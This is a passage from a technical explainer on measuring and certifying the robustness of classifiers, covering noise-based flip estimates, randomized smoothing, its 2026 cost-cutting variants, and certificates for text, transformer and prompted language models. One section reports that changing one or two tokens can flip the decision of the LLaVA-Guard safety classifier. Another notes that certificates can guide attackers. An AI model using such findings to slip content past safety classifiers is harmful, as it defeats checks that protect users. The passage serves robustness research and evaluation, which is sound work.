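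| Largest random change, relative to the flip found | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |

On two standard ImageNet networks, whose inputs have about 150,000 values, random changes of up to 10 times the size caused an error for only 2.5 percent of the images on one network and 1.4 percent on the other. A test with 2,000 random changes would have passed nearly all of the images.

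These errors are rare but far more common than the formula allows. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times the size, the formula gives at most one flip in 10 million draws, so about one image in 5,000 should have shown a flip, but two in five did. The most likely reason is that the search overstated the distances, because it followed only one direction from each image. A flat boundary at 60 percent of the distance found would produce about one flip in 2,000 draws. Boundaries that aren't flat could also contribute.

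### Estimating distance from error rates in noise

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that errors in noise reveal nearby flips. They turned the formula for a flat boundary around:

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If a linear model misclassifies 1 percent of an input's noisy copies at s = 0.1, its decision boundary is 0.23 from the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise at this level has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

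For noise 24 times as long as the boundary distance, Sutton and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 3.3 percent on the flip probability, which is consistent with Ford and colleagues' 1 percent. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise at a fixed multiple of the distance, so flips become rarer as the number of features grows, while Ford and colleagues fix the noise per feature, so its total length grows with the number of features and the flip probability depends only on d/s. In practice, an analyst can use noise to learn about the distance only if the noise is strong enough to cause some flips.

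Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that gives a 1 percent error rate, then ran a gradient-based search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the predicted distance for most images. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

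The estimate can be far off for a single image. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at s = 0.08. The formula predicts that label at a distance of 0.246, and a search for it succeeded at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

In theory the error can be much larger in either direction. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius 5.7 centred on a CIFAR-10 image. At s = 0.1, about 1 percent of noisy copies fall outside it, so the formula gives a distance of 0.23 when the true distance is 5.7. Conversely, a very thin spike of another category could come arbitrarily close to the image without measurably raising the error rate.

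One result does hold for boundaries of any shape, but it applies to the noisy copies, not the original image. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below one half, at least half of the copies are within −s × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, that distance is 0.23. A flat boundary reaches this limit, keeping the typical noisy copy as far from errors as possible for a given error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so a network can't move errors much farther from noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

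Testing a model on noisy inputs can also help expose gradient masking, because the test doesn't use gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that were already known to mask gradients, including ones that compress the image or reduce the number of brightness levels. None of them improved accuracy in noise. But one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes better and was no more accurate in noise. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to investigate a defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence fails.

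### Measuring very rare flips

Plain sampling is slow when flips are rare. At P with s = 0.05, an analyst would need about 3.5 million draws on average to see a single flip. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of the input and compute their score margins.
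2. Keep the 100 copies with the lowest margins, and use the highest of these margins as a threshold.
3. Produce 1,000 new copies by making small random moves from the ones kept. Reject moves that go above the threshold, and choose the rest so that the copies still follow the original noise distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the copies have a margin of zero or below, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

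At P with s = 0.05, the first threshold is a margin of about 0.37. After six rounds that each keep a tenth of the copies, about 29 percent of the next set are flips. The product of these shares, 0.29 × 10⁻⁶, matches the exact probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the method works because each share is large enough to estimate by ordinary sampling, and describes its use for estimating how often self-driving software fails.

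The method relies on the score margin to move towards the boundary. At Q with s = 0.1, almost every noisy copy has a margin of exactly 0.5, so the method cannot pick out a lowest tenth to keep. Its estimate also has no formal error bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, chose not to use it because it appeared to lack guarantees that hold with high probability.

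Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, provide such a guarantee for a simpler question, which is whether the flip probability is below a chosen threshold. Their tool, PROVERO, answers yes or no. The user also chooses a tolerance and an acceptable chance of error. With a threshold of 10 percent, a tolerance of 0.1 points and an error chance of 1 percent, PROVERO does the following:

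- If the flip probability is at most 10 percent, it answers yes with at least 99 percent probability.
- If the flip probability is above 10.1 percent, it answers no with at least 99 percent probability.
- In between, either answer is acceptable.

Estimating the flip probability directly to this precision would take more than 55 million runs of the network, or over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer network. PROVERO instead runs a series of statistical tests designed to need fewer samples, and Baluta and colleagues report that it handles large networks within an hour.

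Baluta and colleagues also measure "adversarial hardness", the largest size of change at which PROVERO still returns "yes" for a very low threshold. It correlates strongly with the sizes of the prediction-flipping changes that searches find. This is expected if boundaries are flat. With 3,072 features, l2 changes and a threshold of one in 1,000, the hardness would then be about 18 times the boundary distance for every input. Adversarial hardness can therefore help rank networks that take the same kind of input, but they warn that it isn't the distance to the nearest flip.

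### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier. Given an input, the averaged classifier returns the category that the original classifier assigns most often to noisy copies of that input. Suppose the original assigns category A to a share p of the copies, and p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the averaged classifier then returns A for every input within an l2 distance of

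certified radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof uses the worst classifier that is consistent with p. When the input moves a distance r, A's share falls most if the original classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s), which is above one half as long as r is below the certified radius.

The proof uses nothing about the original classifier except p, so it covers networks of any size and design, including ones an analyst can only query. The radius is also the largest that can be certified from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary flips just beyond it. At P with s = 0.1, p is 0.9938 and the radius is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, which is the exact boundary distance.

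For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common category as the candidate, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many are in A. Using new copies avoids the bias that would arise from choosing the candidate and measuring its share on the same sample.
3. From this count, compute a value that p exceeds with 99.9 percent confidence.
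4. If this value is above one half, return A and the radius that the formula gives for it. Otherwise, abstain.

At P, about 99,379 of the 100,000 copies would be in A. The lower limit on p would be about 0.993 and the certified radius about 0.246, so estimating p reduces the radius by less than 2 percent. The confidence level applies to each input separately, so up to 50 of 50,000 images could receive a radius that is too large.

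The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the model puts all 100,000 copies in the same category, the analyst can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8 × s. Using ten times as many copies raises this maximum only to about 4.35 × s, so certifying a much larger radius requires stronger noise.

### The averaged classifier is a different model

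The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. At Q with s = 1, about 87 percent of noisy copies are in category A, so the averaged classifier has a certified radius of 1.15. The original classifier's nearest flip is inside that radius, at a distance of 1.06. Most noisy copies of that flip point are still in A, so the averaged classifier still assigns it to A.

The two classifiers can also disagree about an unaltered input. At (0.3, −0.3), the score margin is −0.1, so the original classifier assigns B. But this point is near the corner of B's region, and with s = 1 only about 40 percent of its noisy copies fall inside that region, so the averaged classifier assigns A. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the averaged classifier and run the original many times for each decision.

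Randomized smoothing doesn't need to find any noisy samples that flip the original classifier's prediction, because a unanimous vote gives the largest radius. Sutton and colleagues argue that certification by noise is impractical in high dimensions because finding even one flip would take exponentially many samples. That is a good reason not to use noise to search for flips in the original classifier, but it doesn't apply to smoothing.

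### Accuracy, abstention and running time

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so smoothing usually requires a network trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with s = 0.5. The method gave a correct answer with a certificate, even one of radius zero, for 8.4 percent of images when the network was trained without noise and 63.4 percent when it was trained with noise.

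Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, using the best of the noise levels they tried for each radius:

| l2 radius | Noise level s | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 50-layer network from 2019 certified a larger share of images than LipNeXt, a 2026 model with two billion parameters and a slope bound, which certified 22.4 percent. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, while Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000, which took 110 seconds per image on one graphics processor. They also tested only 500 images, and each of their certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

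Like LipNeXt's, these l2 radii are small for changes that affect every pixel. On an ImageNet input, a radius of 0.5 allows such a change to shift each value by only a third of a brightness step. But a large image remains recognisable under stronger noise per pixel than a small one, so the analyst can choose a larger s at high resolution.

Predicting an image's category takes much less computation than certifying the prediction. With 100 noisy copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and 65 percent were correct at s = 0.25. The procedure abstains if the most common category doesn't have a clear enough lead over the runner-up. It abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

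An attacker can cause many more abstentions. Changing an input by almost the certified radius can reduce the winning category's share to just above one half. The averaged classifier still assigns the same category there, but a finite number of noisy copies can't establish which category has the majority. So the certificate rules out a change of category but doesn't guarantee that the procedure will return an answer.

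### Attempts to cut the cost

Three methods from 2026 greatly reduce the number of times the network has to run, but each weakens the guarantee in some way.

**Proxy certificates.** Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the count with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off on a separate collection of inputs, called a calibration set. In the simplest version of the rule, they count the false approvals in that set and choose the lowest cut-off for which

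(number of false approvals + 1) / (number of calibration inputs + 1) ≤ permitted rate

With 999 calibration inputs and a permitted rate of 5 percent, the cut-off may produce at most 49 false approvals. The actual procedure also accounts for the changes an attacker could make, so one version lowers the permitted rate from 5 percent to 2.7 percent for a radius of 0.14 and noise of 0.5.

On ImageNet at that radius, ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent of predictions with 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy accepted 56 percent with 51. Fifty of those 51 runs determine the majority category, and the other is for the certificate. Running the full procedure on every input the proxy rejected raised the accepted share to 72 percent, with an average of 829 runs per image.

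The guarantee now applies to the average over many inputs. At most 5 percent of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has flipped their category. If the proxy approves 56 percent of inputs, up to 9 percent of the approved ones could be wrong. The rate could exceed 5 percent for a particular category or group of people, or even overall if the calibration set is unlucky. The guarantee holds only if the unaltered inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can also choose which photograph to start from.

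*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how the votes of its noisy copies would split. It uses a calibration set to estimate how much the surrogate tends to overstate the winning share, and subtracts a fixed allowance for this from every prediction before computing the radius. For example, if the surrogate predicts a share of 0.95 and the allowance is 0.02, the radius is s × Φ⁻¹(0.93), or 1.48 × s.

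On image benchmarks, RRISE's certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of direct sampling. It replaced up to 10,000 runs of the original network with one run of the surrogate, and after about 100,000 inputs this had saved as much computation as preparing the training data required. But the fixed allowance can limit large radii. Even if the surrogate gives a probability of 1, an allowance of 0.02 caps the radius at 2.05 × s, compared with 3.8 × s for 100,000 unanimous votes in direct sampling.

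As with the proxy, the stated confidence is an average over inputs, in this case inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. An input that an attacker has altered doesn't come from that distribution. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so a small change to the input might make it overstate the winning share. Direct sampling doesn't have this weakness, because its confidence level holds for any input, altered or not.

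In Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, Lin and colleagues avoid most of the network runs by approximating the network as linear around the input. They use the slopes to calculate how noise would spread the scores. They convert this spread into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. They then draw 100,000 samples from it and apply the usual confidence limit and radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, it reduced the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

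Lin and colleagues' own figures give reason to doubt their claim that the result is a formal guarantee. The confidence limit covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. At Q, for instance, the network is flat, so a linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect, but 13 percent of noisy copies flip when s = 1.

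The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the difference is large in practice. Both methods need evidence that the network classifies more than half of the noisy copies correctly before they can certify a correct prediction at any radius. For networks trained without noise, direct counting established this for 8.4 percent of images, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported it for 85.4 percent. The two figures can't both be right about the same averaged classifier, and only direct counting runs the network on noisy images. Until someone includes the approximation error in the calculation, the radii from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are better treated as estimates, like those from CLEVER.

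### Smoothing a regression output

For a regression model with a cut-off, an analyst can treat the two sides of the cut-off as classes and apply the method above. If the output's size also matters, median smoothing can limit how far the output moves. It returns the median of the model's outputs for many noisy copies of the input. The mean is a poor choice when outputs are unbounded, because a few extreme values could move it by any amount.

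The limit follows from a more general result that Cohen and colleagues mention. If a share p of the noisy outputs lies below some value, then moving the input by a distance r can change that share only to between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s). This holds for every value at once, so the new median must lie between two percentiles of the outputs at the original input:

lower limit = the percentile at Φ(−r/s)
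upper limit = the percentile at Φ(r/s)

For a change of half the noise level, r = s/2, these are about the 31st and 69th percentiles.

The loan applicant from the section on linear models has a score of 1.05, and the cut-off is 1.0. With features measured in standard deviations, the l2 norm of the weights is 0.498. With noise of s = 0.1, the scores of noisy copies therefore have a median of 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. If her features change by up to 0.05, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy scores, or between 1.025 and 1.075. About 16 percent of the original noisy scores are below the cut-off, so the median can't fall below it unless her features change by at least s × Φ⁻¹(0.84), or 0.100. This equals the exact boundary distance calculated earlier because the model is linear.

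For a nonlinear model, the analyst has to estimate the percentiles from a sample and allow for sampling error. With 1,000 noisy outputs and 99.9 percent confidence, this allowance moves the upper limit for r = s/2 from the 692nd smallest output to about the 737th. As with categories, the limits apply to the averaged model. Its median can differ from the original model's output for the same input, so a lender who wants the guarantee has to base decisions on the median.

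## Text classifiers and language models that assign categories

The distances so far assume that an input can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but text changes by whole letters or words. Even a small edit can greatly change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "the treatment did not work" reverses the claim, while "patients saw no benefit" shares no words with the original but keeps its meaning. A classifier may therefore be right to change its label after a small edit, and a robustness measure for text has to separate these correct changes from errors.

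### Four measures of change

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | letters or words inserted, deleted or replaced | one edit can reverse the meaning, and a faithful paraphrase can take dozens |
| Listed substitutions | words exchanged for entries on a fixed list | leaves out changes in length and word order |
| Embedding distance | a norm of the difference between two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in a model | most points in the space correspond to no text |
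| Flip rate over equivalent rewrites | share of rewrites with the same meaning that change the category | depends on which rewrites someone collected |

The first three can serve as boundary distances. The fourth resembles a flip probability, but uses a collection of rewrites instead of random noise. People also have to judge whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning, preferably before they see the model's labels. Suppose 12 of 100 rewrites flip the label. If the judges reject 20 rewrites, including five of those 12, the flip rate is 7 out of 80, or about 9 percent.

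An analyst can compute the exact distance in listed substitutions for a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, because each substitution changes the score independently of the others. If the margin is 0.9 and the worst substitutions for four words lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two largest drops total 0.8 and the three largest total 1.0, so the distance is three substitutions. In a neural network, the effect of one substitution depends on the others. Checking every combination is impractical, because a 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word has 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions.

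### Certificates for word substitutions

Two papers from 2019 used interval propagation to cover all the versions at once. The method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) works as follows:

1. For each word, look up the embeddings of the word and its permitted replacements.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the permitted words.
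3. Run interval propagation on the boxes. A positive lower bound on the margin certifies every combination of substitutions at once.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covered substitutions of letters as well as words, and modelled the permitted changes as a simplex, a shape whose corners are the permitted versions. Both papers trained their networks to keep the bounds tight, as certified training does for images.

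*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried the method on BERT, a widely used and much deeper language model, and found the bounds too loose to use. It also compared methods based on randomized smoothing. One, SAFER, replaces words at random and takes a majority vote. This made the model somewhat more robust, but accuracy on unchanged text fell from 96 to 82 percent, partly because the random replacements connect words with unrelated meanings. The paper's own method, which smooths an internal representation of the text instead, certified 76 percent of film reviews and 91 percent of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

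Certificates for substitutions usually don't cover insertions and deletions. Adding one word shifts the position of every later word, which changes what many networks compute for those words. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, describe this limit in earlier verifiers and propose a method that tracks the positions.

### Points that are not sentences

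A box or simplex around the permitted words also contains points that correspond to no word, and a change of category at one of those points can prevent certification. Suppose the two-input network from the first section classifies a sentence in which only one word can vary. That word can be "good", with the embedding (1, −0.1), or "decent", with the embedding (−0.5, −0.9). Their score margins are 0.3 and 0.1, so both get category A. Their midpoint, (0.25, −0.5), has a margin of −0.25 and gets category B. A verifier that covers the line between the two words correctly reports a change of category there, although neither word produces one.

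A ball around a sentence's embedding can contain no real text other than that sentence. For example, the decision boundary is 0.15 from "good" in l2 distance, while "decent" is 1.7 away. An analyst can certify any radius below 0.15, but the certificate covers only the original text. A larger ball might contain other real sentences, but they wouldn't necessarily mean the same as the original. Before reporting a radius in embedding space, an analyst should check which real texts lie within it.

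The same caution applies to the sentence classifier in VNN-COMP 2026, which has 30 inputs according to Ladner and colleagues. A proof therefore covers a region of a 30-dimensional space but doesn't show which real sentences fall within it.

### What verifiers can prove for transformers

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a step called attention determines how much each token contributes to the representation of the others. Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and simple bounds on such products are loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1.

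*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) tightens these bounds by enclosing each product between two quadratic functions and deriving linear bounds from their tangents. The method verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and its advantage was larger on deeper networks.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the products as polynomials in the changes to the input. They also use the fact that a token's attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, three weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The three minimums add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the constraint on the sum, the ranges would allow the second weight to equal the first.

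They tested two language models, allowing every coordinate of every token's embedding to change by up to 0.002:

| Model and output | Certified | No flip found by search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, positive or negative film review | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2, next token, compared with the 20 leading candidates | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2, next token, compared with the full vocabulary | 40% | not reported |

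GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, far more than the transformers in VNN-COMP 2026. The last two rows matter for classification because a language model can give its answer as a single next token. If the software accepts only a few label tokens, a verifier only has to compare those instead of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

But the certified region is too small to include any token substitution. By the researchers' own calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest one. The results in the table are also not complete proofs, because the method approximates the network as linear and estimates the error of that approximation from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a small test transformer, the error bound that the researchers could prove was at least 75 times the sampled error. They found no counterexample in 450 checks,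 but the sampling could still miss a steep region, as it can with CLEVER.

Zhang and colleagues also enclosed groups of five paraphrases of equal length in sets up to 3,500 times as wide as the small region. They used these sets to study attention inside the first layer of BERT-tiny, not to certify the model's labels.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a set that would cover every combination of synonyms in a sentence by including, for each token, all weighted averages of its synonyms' embeddings. Current verifiers can't carry such a set through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff verify parts of individual layers, using sets built from sampled rewordings. Combining these results into one proof requires every layer's possible outputs to fit inside the set verified for the next. In their example from layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified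 set was still about five times too small.

### Labels from a prompted language model

A prompt for classification usually contains an instruction, a list of categories, some solved examples and the text to classify. The model can assign a different label when any of these change, even if the text itself stays the same. Each kind of change needs its own way of counting flips:

- **Format.** Changes to punctuation, spacing or headings leave the task the same, so every change of label counts as a flip.
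- **Order of options.** The analyst has to compare categories, not letters. If "spam" moves from option A to option B, a change of answer from A to B is not a flip. With two categories, a model that always picks the first option flips on every input when the order is reversed.
- **Solved examples.** A new set of examples affects all the texts at once. Testing 1,000 texts with one alternative set shows the effect of that set, not of changing examples in general, so the analyst needs many sets.
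- **Paraphrase.** Judges have to confirm that the instruction or text still means the same.

The share of inputs whose label flips also depends on how many rewordings are tried. If each rewording independently flips 5 percent of labels, 20 rewordings flip 64 percent of them at least once. So "64 percent of inputs flipped" and "5 percent of rewordings caused a flip" can describe the same model.

Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21 percent of cases when they replaced one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. This shows that small rewordings can alter a language model's output, but the figure is not a label flip rate, because GPT-2 was choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, many of which could continue a sentence equally well. Some replacements may also have changed the meaning, since WordNet's synonyms for a word don't all fit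 every context.

### Separating wording from chance

Many language models choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. The same prompt can then give different labels on different runs, and an analyst who compares one run of each wording will count some of these differences as effects of the wording. To correct for this, the analyst runs each wording twice and computes:

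effect of wording = disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording

Suppose a model labels 200 messages as spam or legitimate, with these results:

| Comparison | Messages with different labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, two runs | 16 | 8% |
| Reworded prompt, two runs | 24 | 12% |
| Original against reworded | 38 | 19% |

The average disagreement within a wording is 10 percent, so more than half of the 19 percent disagreement between wordings would have occurred without any rewording. The remaining 9 points are the effect of the wording. Repeating only the original prompt would have put this effect at 11 points, because the reworded prompt produces less consistent labels. The estimate is imprecise with 200 messages, and treating the three rates as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 15 points.

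If a message gets the label "spam" with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the formula's expected result is (p − q)², which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. The 9 points are the average of this quantity over all messages, not the share of messages whose usual label changed. A message that goes from 90 to 60 percent spam has a value of 0.09 and keeps its usual label, while one that goes from 55 to 45 percent has a value of only 0.01 even though its usual label changes.

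The analyst has to run each prompt many times on each message to find out which messages have a new usual label. If a message gets "spam" in 18 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 7 of 20 with the new one, its usual label has almost certainly changed. If the counts are 11 and 9, the difference could easily be chance.

If the model's scores are available, the analyst can compare the probabilities of the label tokens without sampling. Always picking the highest-scoring token also removes the randomness from sampling. Repeating the prompt is still worthwhile, because rounding errors can differ between runs and change the label when two scores are nearly tied.

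### Inputs that mix words and numbers

Many inputs combine discrete and continuous parts, such as a form with categories and amounts, or a picture with a caption. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend randomized smoothing to such inputs in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise to the continuous part, replace discrete entries at random, and compute one certificate that covers changes to both.

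Suppose a loan form has several amounts and one yes-or-no field for home ownership. We make noisy copies of the form by adding noise with standard deviation s to each amount and switching the home ownership field in a quarter of the copies. The model approves 95 percent of the copies.

If only the amounts change, the usual formula gives a certified radius of s × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.64 × s. If only the field changes, the share of copies with the new value triples from 25 to 75 percent. The share of refusals can therefore at most triple, from 5 to 15 percent, so most copies are still approved.

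Combining the two results would be a mistake. They don't show that the majority survives a new field value and a change of 1.64 × s in the amounts at the same time, because one set of refusals can become more common through both changes. In the worst case, the model refuses copies with the new field value when their amounts lie more than a standard deviations in the direction of the change, and copies with the old value when they lie more than b standard deviations in that direction. For a change of size r in the amounts, the joint certificate solves:

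refusals before: 0.25 × Φ(−a) + 0.75 × Φ(−b) = 0.05
refusals after: 0.75 × Φ(r/s − a) + 0.25 × Φ(r/s − b) = 0.5
with b = a + 2 × ln(3) × s/r

The last line makes both cut-offs correspond to the same likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a copy becomes after the change. The solution is a ≈ 0.89, b ≈ 2.65 and r ≈ 1.24 × s, so the averaged classifier still approves if the field changes and the amounts move by less than 1.24 × s.

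Delattre and colleagues tested the method on census records, using a linear classifier to predict income. They could certify correct labels for over 30 percent of records at a radius of 1.9 standard deviations in the numeric fields when the categorical fields were fixed. When two categorical fields were allowed to change, they could certify no records beyond a radius of 0.75.

They also tested LLaVA-Guard, a language model that reads an image, a text and a written policy, then labels the combination safe or unsafe. They selected 400 memes that the model called unsafe although it called the image and the text safe on their own. For the 100 with a non-trivial certificate, they compared certificates for added text, for changes to the image, and for both:

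| Certificate | Average l2 radius for the image | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

The joint certificate loses little here, but these figures depend on an unusual voting rule. The averaged classifier returns "unsafe" if more than 0.0046 percent of noisy copies are classified as unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. Four unsafe copies out of 10,000 are enough to certify that label for the unaltered input. This low threshold makes it hard to flip a label from unsafe to safe, but it also means that a harmless input is labeled "unsafe" if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is classified that way. The joint calculation took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

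The certificates are much smaller if any token may change, not just added ones, averaging 1.02 tokens for text alone and 0.33 for the joint method. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens in an unsafe prompt is often enough to change the model's decision. Some of these new decisions may be correct, since replacing one word can make a hateful caption harmless. Telling these cases from errors requires reading the altered text, not just counting the changed tokens.

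## What a boundary distance says about robustness

A boundary distance alone doesn't show that the model's classification is correct, that an attacker will fail or that the model is robust in general, although people often use it to support such claims.

### Certified but wrong

A model's prediction stays constant within a certified radius, but it may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that researchers present a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That reading assumes the input is genuine and correctly classified, which a user often can't check.

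If a classifier ignores its input and always gives the same category with a probability of 75 percent, randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s would certify a radius of s × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67 × s, for every input. If that category is "ship" and one image in ten shows a ship, nine in ten of the certificates cover a wrong answer.

An input that an attacker has altered can have a certificate too. In the two-input network, P = (1, 0) belongs to category A and has a certified radius of 0.25. An attacker who lowers x2 by 0.5 moves it to (1, −0.5), which the network assigns to B. That point is also 0.25 from the boundary, and the slope bound certifies the same radius for it. Someone who receives only the altered input and its certificate can't tell that the original input was in A.

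The certificate is more useful if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an input arrives with a certified radius of 0.25, and an attacker could have moved it by at most 0.2. The original input then lies within the radius, so the model assigns it the same category, and the attack hasn't changed the result. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they point out that the shared category may still be wrong. A real attacker may also exceed the limit the analyst assumed.

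Certified accuracy, a common answer to this objection, counts only correctly classified inputs, so the ship classifier would score 10 percent. This works for labelled test data, but inputs in use have no labels, so the user can't tell which certificates apply to correct answers. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, 33.0 percent of test images had a certificate but only 27.5 percent were also classified correctly, so about one certified image in six was misclassified. A user could expect a similar share of errors among new certified images only if the new images resembled the test set and nobody had altered them.

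Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who needn't search within the certified radius because no input there changes the model's prediction. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This gives limited protection, because an attacker who has the weights, or can query the model often enough, may be able to compute the radius anyway.

They consider the opposing view that some protection is better than none, and answer that a "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other security measures. This is plausible, but they don't present a study of how users behave.

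### Changes that a radius leaves out

A certificate in one norm gives some protection in others, but often very little. If each of n features changes by e, the l2 length of the change is √(n × e²), or e × √n. An l2 radius R therefore covers all l-infinity changes up to e only if

R ≥ e × √n

The table gives the largest change in each norm that a certificate of radius R is guaranteed to cover. These values follow from a theorem by Cullen and colleagues.

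| Certificate | l1 changes | l2 changes | l-infinity changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 radius R | R | R/√n | R/n |
| l2 radius R | R | R | R/√n |
| l-infinity radius R | R | R | R |

Distances converted from one norm to another are minimums, and the model may tolerate larger changes. The loan applicant has an l2 distance of 0.100 over three features, which guarantees an l-infinity distance of at least 0.058. Her exact l-infinity distance is 0.062. The gap between the guaranteed and exact distances is small with three features but large with thousands.

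Sparse changes can also fall outside a certificate. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in every norm, so neither an l2 radius of 0.5 nor an l-infinity radius of 8/255 covers it.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, shows how to match a certificate to the changes an attacker can make. Li uses language models with eight billion parameters that read a description of network traffic and label it as normal or as a type of attack. An attacker can directly set some features in the description, such as the size of the packets sent, but not others, such as the size of the server's replies. Li adds noise only to the features the attacker can directly set, and the certificate covers only those.

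The table shows results for one of the two models. The attacker may change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 after rescaling, and the third column gives the l2 radius that this requires. The last two columns give certified accuracy.

| Data set | Features the attacker sets | l2 radius needed | At l2 radius 0.05 | At the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% |
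| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% |

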